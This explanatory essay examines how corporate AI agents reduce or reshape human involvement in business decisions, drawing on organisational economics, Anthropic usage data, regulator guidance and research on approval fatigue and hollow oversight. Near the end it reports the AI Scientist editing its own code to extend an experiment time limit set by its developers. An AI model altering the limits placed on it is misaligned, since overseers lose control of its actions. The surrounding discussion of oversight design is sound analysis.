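# How far corporate AI agents reduce human involvement in business decisions

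## What it means for software to take a business decision

A business decision is a choice that commits a company's money, goods or promises, such as which supplier to use, whether to refund a customer or how much credit to extend. Companies have left parts of such choices to software for decades. More recently they have begun to use AI agents, programs usually built on a language model that can read documents, look up records and then place the order or send the refund. How much this reduces people's role depends on which part of the decision the software takes over and whether the people who handle the rest can still judge what they approve.

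### Agents and multi-agent systems

Anthropic acknowledges in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that there is no agreed definition of an agent. The company, which makes the Claude models and sells agents that run on them, uses the term for an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. A chatbot without tools can only produce text.

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* gives the example of an employee who asks an agent to file the receipts from a business trip. The agent transcribes each photo, picks out the vendor and the amount, chooses an expense category and submits the claim in the company's system. If the system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent may ask whether it should look up the expense policy, and then try again. It repeats a loop of planning, acting and checking the result until it finishes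 or needs a person. The company can limit what the agent does on its own with standing instructions, such as flagging any sum over $100 or never submitting a claim without the employee's confirmation.

A multi-agent system consists of several agents that exchange messages, divide up work or vote on one task. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes one in which a lead agent plans how to research a user's question and then creates other agents that search at the same time. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's regulator for digital technology and media, also lists chains, in which each agent's output becomes the next one's input, and swarms, in which agents work in parallel and hand tasks to one another. One advantage for a company is that each agent can have its own permissions, so the agent that compares suppliers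 need not be able to pay them.

### The four stages of a decision

"Taking a decision" covers several jobs, and the standard way to separate them is older than any of this software. Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, distinguish four steps:

- initiation, or proposing what to do with the firm's resources;
- ratification, or choosing which proposals go ahead;
- implementation, or carrying out what someone has ratified;
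- monitoring, or measuring how the decision-makers performed and rewarding them accordingly.

They group proposing and carrying out as decision management, since the same people usually do both, and ratifying and monitoring as decision control. (Economists also say "agent" for a person who acts on someone else's behalf. The "decision agents" in this paper are people.)

Fama and Jensen wanted to explain how large companies survive when the managers who make the decisions do not bear most of the gains and losses. They argued that such organizations separate the management of a decision from its control, so that no individual has exclusive rights to both. Auditors apply the same idea on a small scale when they recommend that whoever bills customers should not also receive or record the payments. The exception is a small firm where one or two people hold all the relevant knowledge. It is cheaper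 to let them do everything, and the firm is protected because they are risking their own money.

That exception does not apply to software, which owns no shares and loses nothing when a purchase goes wrong. So the case for a separate check on an agent holds even in a two-person company, though for a different reason. Fama and Jensen worried mainly about managers who serve themselves at the owners' expense. With an agent, the more ordinary worry is a mistake or a badly written instruction.

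### Formal and real authority

Humans who keep the ratifying stage may still not control the decision. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains why by distinguishing formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what is decided.

Their model has a superior and a subordinate who must choose one project, or none, from several that look identical until somebody investigates. At least one of them would be seriously harmful. The superior learns what the projects are worth with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*, and each can raise the odds by putting in more effort. An informed superior picks the project that suits the firm best, worth *B*. If only the subordinate is informed, the subordinate recommends a personal favourite, which is worth on average a fraction α of *B* to the superior. The superior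 then approves it. Choosing blind risks the harmful project, and refusing means that nothing happens at all. Before the cost of the superior's own effort, the expected payoff is therefore

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*.

Suppose *E* is 0.1 and *e* is 0.9. Out of 100 decisions, the superior's own judgement settles 10 and the subordinate's settles 81. In the other 9, nobody knows enough to act. The records would list 91 projects, all approved by the superior, but in 81 of them the superior had kept only the right to decide.

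In this account, rubber-stamping is the best choice available to a superior who lacks the information to do better, rather than a sign of laziness, so urging superiors to "review carefully" would change little. Aghion and Tirole identify conditions that make it more common. Superiors rubber-stamp more when they have too many matters to look into any of them properly, and when a project is urgent, because investigation delays it. Their model also implies that superiors check less when the subordinate is better informed and better aligned, because the gain from a little more checking is proportional to (1 − α*e*)*B*. With α and *e* both at 0.5 the gain is 0.75*B*; with both at 0.9 it is 0.19*B*. It is sensible to scrutinize good subordinates less, but the superior is then less likely to catch the occasional bad proposal.

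All of this also applies to a manager who approves an agent's proposals, particularly when the agent can draft them faster than anyone can read them. Other parts of the theory fit less well. For example, Aghion and Tirole's subordinate works harder when the boss interferes less, which has no obvious counterpart in software. But the people around the software do respond to incentives. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, by Athey, Bryan and Gans, models a firm that can give a decision either to an employee or to an AI. The AI's choices may match the firm's interests more closely, but the firm also has to give the employee a reason to keep learning about the options. An account of the work from Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020) describes the danger as people who "fall asleep at the wheel".

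In Aghion and Tirole's model, even an uninformed superior may withhold approval until the subordinate supplies evidence that rules out the harmful option, provided the superior can verify it. A software agent that buys things would then need to attach the competing quotes as well as the name of the winning supplier.

In one case from public administration, staff had formal authority over decisions but little real control. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), recounts that advisers could change the classification, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes. The EDPS argues more generally that when a person accepts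 an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated, whatever its legal status.

### One purchase order, handled three ways

A hypothetical factory needs spare bearings for its machines, and at first only staff handle the purchase. A storekeeper notices that stock is low and proposes an order. The maintenance manager checks the need and the price, then approves the order, and a buyer sends it to the supplier. When the bearings arrive, a clerk matches the delivery to the invoice. Every few months, the manager reviews what the purchases cost and whether they came on time.

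In the second version, an agent reads the stock records and the repair schedule, collects quotes and drafts the order. The manager still approves each order, the buyer still sends it, and people still check what arrives. Formally, the agent only proposes orders, but how much real authority it has depends on what the manager sees. If a draft shows only one supplier and one total, the manager can't tell from it whether the agent missed a cheaper supplier, and a manager with forty drafts waiting is unlikely to check.

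In the third version the agent may place any order up to $1,000 without asking. Below that limit it proposes, ratifies and carries out.

| Stage | Staff only | Agent drafts | Agent buys within a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposing | Storekeeper | Agent | Agent |
| Ratifying | Manager, order by order | Manager, order by order | Manager sets the limit and approves larger orders |
| Carrying out | Buyer | Buyer | Agent |
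| Monitoring | Clerk and manager | Clerk and manager | Clerk and manager, with the agent's log |

The manager in the third version still ratifies, but now ratifies a rule that covers many future orders. Firms did this with people long before they did it with software, and Aghion and Tirole mention purchasing as a decision that headquarters very often leave to a division. But small orders now lack the separation that Fama and Jensen describe, except at the last stage, so it matters a good deal that the clerk, and not the purchasing agent, confirms that the bearings arrived.

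### In the loop and on the loop

An agent is commonly said to have a "human in the loop" if a person must approve its actions before they take effect, and a "human on the loop" if it acts without prior approval while a person watches and can step in. AI Forum NZ's *Define Human Oversight Points*, guidance from a New Zealand industry body, makes much the same distinction. The agent that drafts orders has a human in the loop. The agent with a spending limit has a human on the loop for small orders and in the loop for large ones. IMDA also describes this mixture, using the example of an agent that needs approval only for payments above a set amount.

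People use "in the loop" in different ways, which can cause confusion when companies report what they do. The consultancy Deloitte uses it for people and AI passing work back and forth, which need not involve any approval. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* recognize "in the loop", "on the loop" and a broader "human-in-command" approach. *Human Agency and Oversight* defines "in the loop" as the capability to intervene in every decision cycle, and warns that this is often "neither possible nor desirable". Even where a person must give approval, one approval can cover a single step or a whole plan. One feature of Anthropic's coding agent asks the user to approve a whole plan in advance, because people who face dozens of separate prompts sometimes tune them out.

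Aghion and Tirole had already analysed something close to the on-the-loop arrangement under the name "contingent delegation". The subordinate starts without permission, and the superior may stop the project later, at a cost. The superior therefore steps in only when the loss from leaving a decision in place exceeds the cost of reversing it. If the factory must pay $150 to return a shipment, a manager who discovers an overcharge will accept it if it is $60 but send the parts back if it is $600. Even if they notice everything, a person on the loop is therefore a weaker check than a person in it, and provides no check on irreversible actions.

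### Less than what?

Software was already making individual business decisions without human approval before language-model agents arrived. Lenders score credit applications by formula and approve many of them automatically. Software places every bid in the advertising auctions that run while a web page loads, and trading programs buy and sell shares far faster than a person could approve each order. People in these businesses choose the models, set the limits and study the results. Much of this software follows fixed rules; IMDA points out that software agents are not a new idea, and the EDPS counts rule-based systems as automated decision-making whether or not they contain any AI. So a claim that agents have reduced human involvement needs a comparison with what the company did before. If the factory's old stock system already reordered bearings whenever the shelf held fewer than ten, an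 agent that takes over the job replaces a rule rather than a storekeeper. The agent may even increase human involvement if it asks about an odd price that the old rule would have ignored. Some agents also make decisions that nobody made before, such as how to negotiate orders too small to be worth a buyer's time.

### What to count

A measure of human involvement could count decisions, the money at stake or the time people spend. Counting decisions requires defining what one decision is. When Anthropic studied its business customers' traffic, it had to analyse individual tool calls, each a single use of a tool by an agent, because it could not see how the calls fitted together into tasks. Such a count gives more weight to jobs with many small steps, and it may miss reviews that happen later in the customer's own offices. Two reasonable indicators of involvement can also move in opposite directions.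 In Anthropic's data on its coding agent, experienced users more often let the agent run without approving each action, but they also interrupt it more.

Even with an agreed unit, the three measures can give different results. Suppose the factory places 100 orders a month, 90 for $200 each and 10 for $20,000 each, or $218,000 in all. Without the agent, the manager spends ten minutes on each small order and an hour on each large one. If the agent drafts every order, the manager reviews each small one for thirty seconds and each large one for fifteen minutes. If the agent places the small orders itself, the manager again spends an hour on each large order, plus two hours a month reading the log.

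| | Staff only | Agent drafts | Agent buys within a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders a person approves | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| Money a person approves | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| Manager's time per month | 25 hours | 3¼ hours | 12 hours |

The drafting agent has cut the manager's time on purchasing by 87%, but the first two measures have not changed. If the factory then switched from drafting to the spending limit, a person would approve only one in ten orders instead of all of them, but purchasing would take nearly four times as much of the manager's time.

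## Four views of how agents change human decision-making in firms

In the hypothetical factory, one version of the manager approves every order the agent drafts, and another sets a $1,000 limit and reads the log. Both are involved in purchasing, but people disagree about which is in control and whether either needs to be. Four views recur in the writing of AI companies, researchers, regulators and consultants. Some hold that people should hand routine decisions to agents but still set the goals and limits and handle the exceptions. Others think agents are too unreliable for that, so people will keep making those decisions themselves. Some researchers fear that people will keep approving decisions they can no longer judge. British financial regulators put most weight on whether an identified person is accountable for what the firm does, with or without an agent.

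### Delegation: people set limits and handle exceptions

In *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents*, Anthropic describes a central tension between an agent's autonomy and human oversight. An agent that waits for permission at every step saves little time, but people still need control over how it works. Anthropic's first answer is to set different permissions for different actions. For example, a user might let Claude read a calendar at any time but require approval before it sends an invitation.

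For longer jobs, Anthropic prefers users to approve the whole plan, since it finds that they most want to exercise judgement at that stage. They can still step in later if the work goes wrong. The agent can also return a decision to the user. Anthropic trains Claude on ambiguous situations and reinforces pausing instead of guessing. It reports that users interrupt only slightly more often on complex tasks than on simple ones, while Claude checks in about twice as often. The company admits that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

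Anthropic concludes from this that a regulation requiring people to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It takes oversight to mean "being in a position to intervene when it matters". The company also believes that current models could handle more autonomy than users give them, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang".

Anthropic has a commercial interest in that conclusion, and much of its evidence comes from programmers who use its coding tool. It acknowledges that software is a favourable case, since a programmer can test the code before release. In law, medicine or finance, checking an agent's output may take a lot of effort, and sometimes as much expertise as producing it. Someone in those fields who approves a plan and then steps in only if something looks wrong could miss many errors.

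Many executives nevertheless expect their companies to move in this direction. Deloitte's *AI Agents are Only the Beginning* (2026) surveyed 501 people in the United States, from senior managers to top executives, between April and June. Of these, 61% expected most of their organization's agents to be largely autonomous within four years, with people mainly overseeing them. The same share expected agents to power most of their processes, running continuously to support decisions in real time. Many of the 20 executives and technical leaders Deloitte interviewed said that routine, structured tasks should increasingly run on their own, while creative, strategic and high-judgement work should keep relying on human oversight. One vice president of engineering thought that at least 30% to 40% of people's time would shift to observing agents.

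These forecasts come from people with a stake in them. Every respondent was involved in their organization's agent strategy or its implementation, every organization was at least piloting agents, and Deloitte advises companies on such projects. Most of the change they foresee is more than two years away. Only 31% expected to rebuild around half of their processes for agents within two years, while 74% expected to do so within four. 70% named an inability to trust and govern agents as an obstacle to wider use, and 21% considered their business processes ready. Most respondents do not want to remove people altogether, since three-quarters agreed that collaboration between people and agents creates more value than automation alone.

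### Bounded use: agents stay on short workflows

Engineers who build agents for companies describe a more cautious practice. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed practitioners about 86 systems in pilot or full use. They conclude that the main obstacle is reliability, which they define as the probability that a system runs without failure for a given period in a given environment.

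For most business tasks, teams have no quick way to tell whether an agent got the answer right, which makes it hard to test the agent until it is reliable enough to leave alone. They can check code quickly by compiling it and running its tests, but when an agent helps clinicians obtain insurance approval, its mistakes show up only later, as financial losses or delays for patients. Agents also make more mistakes as tasks grow more complex, especially when they have to combine several kinds of data.

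The teams responded by limiting what their agents do. The insurance agent looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. It has some freedom within each step but cannot change the sequence. Another company's agent investigates faults in live software and writes bug reports, but cannot alter the software. Elsewhere, an agent recommends a repair and an engineer decides whether to carry it out. About two-thirds of the systems ran for ten steps or fewer before a person intervened.

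Pan and colleagues describe this as a deliberate trade of capability for control. They suggest that keeping a person in the loop could "endure as a deliberate design principle" instead of disappearing as models improve.

Their research ended in November 2025, and developers have since replaced the models the teams used, such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, with much stronger ones. Better models make fewer mistakes, which weakens part of the argument, but they do not make an insurance decision any quicker to verify. Some teams also found that a newer model could break a working system, because they had fitted their instructions and tests to the old model's behaviour.

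Bank of Singapore is a more recent example of the same caution. According to IMDA, the Singaporean regulator, the bank uses agents to draft memos on where a client's wealth came from. The agents extract figures from tax filings and property documents, write the draft and check it. They start work only when a predefined workflow triggers them, and they have no authority to accept a client. Designated staff review the draft at critical points and give final approval.

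A limit on the number of steps is only a rough limit on authority, since an agent with the wrong permissions could commit a company to a bad contract in one step. Anthropic attributes the tight limits to users who have yet to catch up with what models can do, while Pan and colleagues attribute them to engineers responding sensibly to work that is hard to check. Anthropic's explanation implies that firms will loosen the limits as they gain experience, whereas Pan and colleagues' implies that they will do so mainly where someone finds a faster way to verify the results.

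### Hollow oversight: people stay but lose the ability to judge

Both of those views have a person either watch the agent or approve its work. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) doubt that people can do either under present conditions. They argue that the way companies build and deploy agents undermines the human oversight those companies rely on.

The first premise is that somebody has to supervise agents as they work. Agents can take wrong actions that are costly or impossible to reverse. Developers cannot test for every such action beforehand, because agents are meant to handle situations on their own that nobody has listed. Checking only the finished output also misses some errors.

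Next, they argue that this supervision is too demanding for people. Users are trying to get their own work done while judging the agent's plan, its choice of tools and the possible consequences. The record of the agent's activity is long and dense, and it grows faster than anyone can read it. Repeated requests for permission cause "approval fatigue". Reviewers are also subject to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, and to anchoring, which makes them more likely to agree with a recommendation if they see it before forming their own view.

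Mitchell and colleagues also argue that supervising agents erodes the skills that supervision requires, so hiring more reviewers would not be enough to solve the problem. They take this idea from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who described an "irony of automation" in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is when the machine fails. By the same reasoning, a buyer who has spent two years approving an agent's choices has had little practice at negotiating prices, and a newly hired buyer may never learn how.

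Aghion and Tirole's model suggests why a firm might not notice that a manager is losing skill. Suppose the manager can at first judge half of all proposals independently, and the agent is informed about nine in ten. Out of 100 decisions, the manager settles 50 and the agent settles 45 of the rest. If the manager's skill then fades until they can judge only one proposal in ten, the manager settles 10 and the agent settles 81. The firm would record 95 approved projects before the decline and 91 after it.

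The last premise is that weak oversight may also change the agents. Developers commonly train models on human feedback and evaluate agents partly by how users respond to them. A tired reviewer may approve any plan that reads well, including a doubtful one that an alert reviewer might not approve. If developers count every such approval as a success, training could unintentionally favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim, which would make careful review even less likely.

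Passi and Singh (2026) make a related argument in *The Oversight Fallacy*, drawing on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests agents. They point out that people who use an agent delegate discretion as well as action, because the agent also decides how to do the task, and its choices may not be visible in the result. They argue that a pause button is therefore little help to someone who cannot tell what the agent has done or when to press it. A highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because its users become complacent.

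Mitchell and colleagues respond to three objections. The first is that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that a person must authorize while following a plan with many steps. They also think agents are improving too quickly for people to adjust.

Another objection is that better explanations and logs will give reviewers what they need. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, and some of their own proposals are tools of this kind. But an explanation may be wrong, and it is useful only to a reviewer with the attention and knowledge to question it. No interface can make up for a reviewer's lack of expertise or a session that is too long.

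The most far-reaching objection is that oversight will become unnecessary once developers have aligned AI systems to reliably do what people want. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has yet demonstrated the necessary advances, and that regulations currently require human oversight. They also doubt that training on users' preferences alone can achieve alignment, because users tend to prefer fluent, agreeable answers even when these make them less sceptical.

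Mitchell and colleagues still support human oversight. They suggest that reviewers record their own decision before they see the agent's, and that experts regularly do the work without AI. They also suggest that firms rotate people between tasks, plant known errors in an agent's output to see who notices, and avoid asking people to approve work from which they benefit. Another measure is to track how long reviewers spend on each case. They acknowledge that this is a form of workplace surveillance, and a reviewer who knows about it could wait before clicking "approve".

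Some of the premises are better supported than others. Mitchell and colleagues can draw on decades of research into how people rely on automation, but their evidence that AI use erodes skill includes early findings on essay writing and users' own accounts. The effect on training is a hypothesis, which they label "potential". Anthropic also found that experienced users interrupt its coding agent more often, which fits poorly with the idea that attention simply fades, although those users may be attempting harder work.

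### Named responsibility: someone answers for the agent

Long before AI agents arrived, senior bankers could not inspect every decision made in their name. Britain's response to the financial crisis included the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which took effect in 2016. According to the Bank of England's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026), the regime ensures that firms identify the appropriate senior decision-makers and that these people are clear about their responsibilities.

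*Is agentic AI the greatest test of the SMCR so far?*, an article by Finn, Stringer and Nakvi for the firm PA Consulting, notes that the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SMCR) has never required senior managers to do everything themselves. Each is accountable for a defined area of business and must be able to show that they took reasonable steps to manage it. On this reasoning, giving refunds to an agent is much like giving them to a department. The executive in charge need not see each refund, but should have set sensible limits, arranged checks and acted on warnings. This view can accommodate unreliable agents and tired reviewers, provided that somebody has both a reason to find out about these problems and the power to act on them.

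*The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), written for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of British financial firms, considers how well the regime suits AI. It describes a spectrum of five arrangements, in which a person uses AI as a tool, works alongside it, chooses among options it recommends, authorizes actions it has prepared, or only monitors it as it acts within agreed limits. No firm that contributed wanted to change the regime's model of accountability, and Mills agrees that it still applies. But a summary by the law firm Skadden, *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026), shows that the review's finding that the regime "remains robust" covers the first three arrangements, in which a person still makes the decision. Mills expects accountability to be harder to trace in the last two, especially where models change over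 time and firms depend on outside suppliers.

It is also unclear what "reasonable steps" would mean for an executive whose agents are hard to understand, according to *The Mills Review*, a commentary by another law firm, CMS. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports that Parliament's Treasury Committee asked the FCA to explain by the end of 2026 how much assurance it expects from senior managers over harm caused through AI.

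IMDA applies a looser version of the principle to companies in general. It says that organizations and the people who oversee agents remain accountable for them, but accepts that continuous oversight of every workflow is impractical at scale. It recommends linking each agent's identity to a human user, a department or a supervising agent, so the link need not be to a person. The framework is voluntary, but Chan points out in *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* that organizations are still legally accountable for what their agents do.

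Even a firm that allocates responsibility carefully may divide it among several people. In one of IMDA's examples, PwC Singapore uses agents to draft parts of internal reports. A "use case owner" is accountable for responsible use, a risk team advises on controls, a technical team builds and monitors the system, and subject specialists check each draft. If a wrong figure reaches a finished report, the owner, the technical team and the specialist could each reasonably say that somebody else should have caught it.

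In *As AI Agents Scale Across the Enterprise* (2026), the consultancy KPMG advises managers to document who owns the outcomes before giving agents more to do, and to specify who sets the boundaries, who validates the results and who intervenes. KPMG argues that this lets companies expand faster because teams trust the system. Its *Growing adoption signals progress as cost visibility and accountability drive AI value* (2026) also reports that companies whose chief executives are accountable for AI-based decisions are more likely to see business value, though this correlation cannot show that the accountability caused it.

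Passi and Singh see a danger in making someone responsible for an agent's decisions when that person cannot see how the agent reached them. They call such people "moral crumple zones", an existing term for people who are better placed to take the blame for harm than to prevent it.

### Where the views are compatible

A company can adopt different views for different decisions. Dayos, which sells agents for office administration, told IMDA that it scored each type of request to its own IT help desk by how severe a mistake would be, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. It used the scores to decide how much the agent was allowed to do.

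| Type of request | Share of requests | Agent's role | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password resets, access requests | 60% | Proposes a fix and carries it out | The employee who asked confirms it; a reviewer audits a sample biweekly |
| Failed connections, accounting-system updates | 30% | Diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix | An engineer approves it |
| Security changes, live software releases | 10% | None | Staff handle the request |

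Password resets are an example of delegation, while requests that need an engineer's approval are an example of bounded use. Dayos may change how requests are divided, since it says it will reconsider some of the riskiest ones as safeguards improve.

Like Anthropic, Mitchell and colleagues think that constant approval requests dull attention, and they would let people review larger pieces of work at once. They also recommend specifying what an agent may do without approval, so that people can save their attention for decisions that need it. But Anthropic expects people who no longer approve routine actions to notice when something goes wrong, whereas Mitchell and colleagues expect them to lose touch with the work.

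All of these arrangements depend on limits that the agent cannot change. Passi and Singh cite the AI Scientist, which Sakana AI built to automate research. Its developers limited how long each experiment could run. When experiments exceeded the limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of shortening the experiments. IMDA therefore advises companies to block forbidden actions through access controls rather than rely on instructing the agent to avoid them.

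Named responsibility is easy to combine with delegation, since executives already answer for work they delegate to staff. It can also take account of hollow oversight if the executive must also check the reviewers. IMDA suggests measuring how often reviewers overrule an agent and how long they take. However, a low rate of overruling could mean either that the reviewers are inattentive or that the agent is excellent. Planting errors, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend, would help a firm distinguish between the two.

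Bounded use and hollow oversight are harder to reconcile. The teams that Pan and colleagues studied rely on people as the final check because agents still make mistakes. If Mitchell and colleagues are right, that check weakens the longer people depend on it.

### Four questions that divide them

Much of the remaining disagreement turns on four questions that evidence can help to answer.

- **Which stages of a decision have moved to agents?** Deloitte's respondents expect most agents to act largely on their own within four years. Pan and colleagues found that in 2025 people usually still checked or approved the work.
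- **Can agreement among agents replace human judgement?** Dayos names verification by several agents as one of the safeguards that might justify more automation, and IMDA suggests using agents to monitor other agents. This works only if the agents do not all make the same mistakes.
- **Do human reviewers catch agents' errors?** Bounded use depends on their doing so. Mitchell and colleagues expect them to get worse at it with time.
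- **Does an executive's sign-off create accountability?** It may give someone with authority a reason to improve the system, or it may only settle in advance who takes the blame.

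## How much human involvement usage data and company surveys show

AI model providers can see what agents do on their systems, and researchers can ask companies how they supervise those agents. Usage records show behaviour more directly, but each provider sees only the work done on its own systems. Surveys can cover whole companies, but their writers use words such as "autonomy" in very different ways.

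### Nearly a million tool calls

For its February 2026 study, Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API, which other businesses use to build Claude into their own software. It then used Claude to estimate whether a person was involved in each call, what safeguards applied and whether anyone could undo the action. These estimates were based on the call and its context, including the customer's standing instructions and the conversation so far.

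On these estimates, 73% of the calls had a human in the loop in some way, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. Only 0.8% of the actions, or about 8,000 in the sample, appeared irreversible. Anthropic gives the example of sending an email to a customer.

The phrase "in some way" makes this a looser test than approval before an action takes effect. The test was also hard to apply because, for example, an agent that moderates messages reads text written by people who have no control over the agent. When Anthropic checked a selection of labels by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none. The company therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as an upper bound.

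The 73% figure is an upper limit only on the human involvement visible in the traffic. Customers may also review the work later, where Anthropic cannot observe it, so the share of work that a person checks at some point could be higher or lower than 73%.

Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, while customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each accounted for no more than a few percentage points. The average is therefore a poor guide to how often people are involved in decisions about refunds or supplier contracts. It would be the same if people were involved in 90% of software calls and about 56% of the rest, or in 60% of software calls and about 86% of the rest.

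Long jobs can also dominate the count. If a programmer supervises an agent through 99 calls and another agent issues a refund in one unsupervised call, the result is 99% human involvement, although a person was involved in only one of the two jobs.

Anthropic found that humans were less involved in harder work. They were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67% of calls on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. The company suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that experienced users, who delegate more, may assign a disproportionate share of complex tasks. If so, companies that give agents harder work could reduce human involvement without deciding to supervise them less.

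Claude also scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, and Anthropic averaged the scores over groups of similar calls. Sending meeting reminders scored 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk. Retrieving patients' medical records was riskier, at 4.4, but scored only 3.2 for autonomy. Few groups scored high on both, as one would expect if companies keep people involved in risky work. But Claude had no fixed criteria for each score, and some results are debatable. Trading cryptocurrency for profit, for example, scored 7.7 for autonomy and only 2.2 for risk. Anthropic could not tell whether those trades were real, and it suspects that many of the riskiest calls were tests.

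### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its own coding agent. Users with fewer than 50 sessions behind them chose full auto-approval, which lets the agent act without asking permission, in roughly 20% of sessions. Among those who had reached 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions rose as well. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in around 9%. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.)

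Anthropic in effect interprets the data as showing that people move from in the loop to on the loop. That is plausible, but Claude Code asks for approval by default, so some users may have changed a setting they never wanted. The users with 750 sessions are also unusual, because the data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025 and the study came out five months later, so they must have averaged about five sessions a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to delegate from the start.

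Users also interrupt for reasons other than checking the agent's work. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In other cases, users already had what they needed or wanted to take the next step themselves. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they correct or inform Claude in about 3% of turns. Whether that is enough depends on how often Claude makes mistakes.

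Some decisions return to the user because Claude stops. In 35% of these stops, it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it requested approval or confirmation.

Even if users auto-approve more sessions as they gain experience, the overall share of auto-approved sessions may not rise over time, because new users keep arriving. Suppose half of all users are new and auto-approve 20% of their sessions, while the other half are experienced and auto-approve 40%. If everyone has the same number of sessions, the average is 30%. If the number of users then doubles and all the added users are new, the average falls to 25%, although nobody has become more careful. Claude Code's user base did double between January and mid-February 2026.

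Two of Anthropic's measures show change over time. The length of turns at the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. But only about one turn in a thousand runs that long, and the median stayed at around 45 seconds. Among Anthropic's staff, human interventions per session fell from an average of 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This is the study's most direct evidence of declining involvement, though it comes from employees of the company that makes the agent.

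### Who makes the choices in a session

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) comes closer to counting decisions. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each to the person or to Claude. It separated planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as finished, from execution decisions, such as which files to change. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

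Planning here includes both proposing ideas and approving them, so the figures do not measure how often people merely approved Claude's ideas.

Each instruction led to about ten actions on average. A typical novice session had about five actions per instruction, compared with 12 for an expert in the subject. Expert sessions also reached verified success, such as passing tests, more than twice as often as novice ones. A long stretch of unsupervised work can therefore mean that the user knew exactly what they wanted and put more into one instruction, rather than that they lost control.

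The study leaves out non-interactive use, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity. In a business, this could include an agent that starts whenever an invoice arrives, with nobody present to plan the work. The 70% figure therefore covers only interactive use, and human involvement across all uses of Claude Code is probably lower.

Over the seven months, the share of these sessions devoted to analysing data or writing documents and other prose doubled from about 10% to 20%. Outside software, the fastest-growing groups of users were in management, sales and law.

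Anthropic's June 2026 Economic Index, part of a series on how people use Claude, rates how much Claude decides for itself in different products, on a scale from 1 ("none") to 5 ("extreme"). Conversations in Claude Code averaged 0.37 points higher than those in chat and in Cowork, another Anthropic product for longer tasks. The gap appeared in 26 of the 31 types of output shown.

About two-thirds of the difference arose because people delegated more when they did the same tasks in Claude Code. For blog posts and articles, the median chat or Cowork conversation took 13 rounds of discussion, while the median Claude Code session contained a single human prompt. The rest came from differences in what people made with each product. Claude Code users also tend to have more capable models, but Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher when Anthropic compared only conversations that used its Sonnet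 model.

A gap of 0.37 is modest on a scale that spans four points, though Anthropic may have understated the contrast between chatbots and agents by grouping Cowork with chat. People also choose their product, and those who want to discuss every paragraph may prefer chat. Even so, the blog posts illustrate how a person's role can shrink when the task stays the same. Someone who goes through 13 rounds has many chances to change the argument, while someone who writes one prompt can change it only in that prompt or after reading the finished piece.

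### What the builders of agents report

Pan and colleagues studied a wider range of businesses but far fewer systems. Their interviews covered 20 agents, of which 14 were in production and six were pilots. The 86 systems in their survey came from 306 valid responses. The most common fields were technology, finance and corporate services. The work ran from April to November 2025.

In the survey, 68% of systems ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% for fewer than five. Only 60 people answered this question, so 68% is about 41 systems. A person involved every few steps has many chances to step in, but these percentages don't measure what people do with those chances.

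The researchers also report that 74% of systems depended primarily on human evaluation. This is a share of systems, so it doesn't show what share of decisions a person approves. Only 31 people answered, and they could choose several methods; 52% also used a language model to judge the output. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

"Evaluation" here includes both testing an agent during development and checking its live work. Several interviewed teams had a language model assign each output a confidence score. They sent the low-confidence cases to experts and checked only a random sample of the rest. Such a system relies on human evaluation even if people don't check most of its output.

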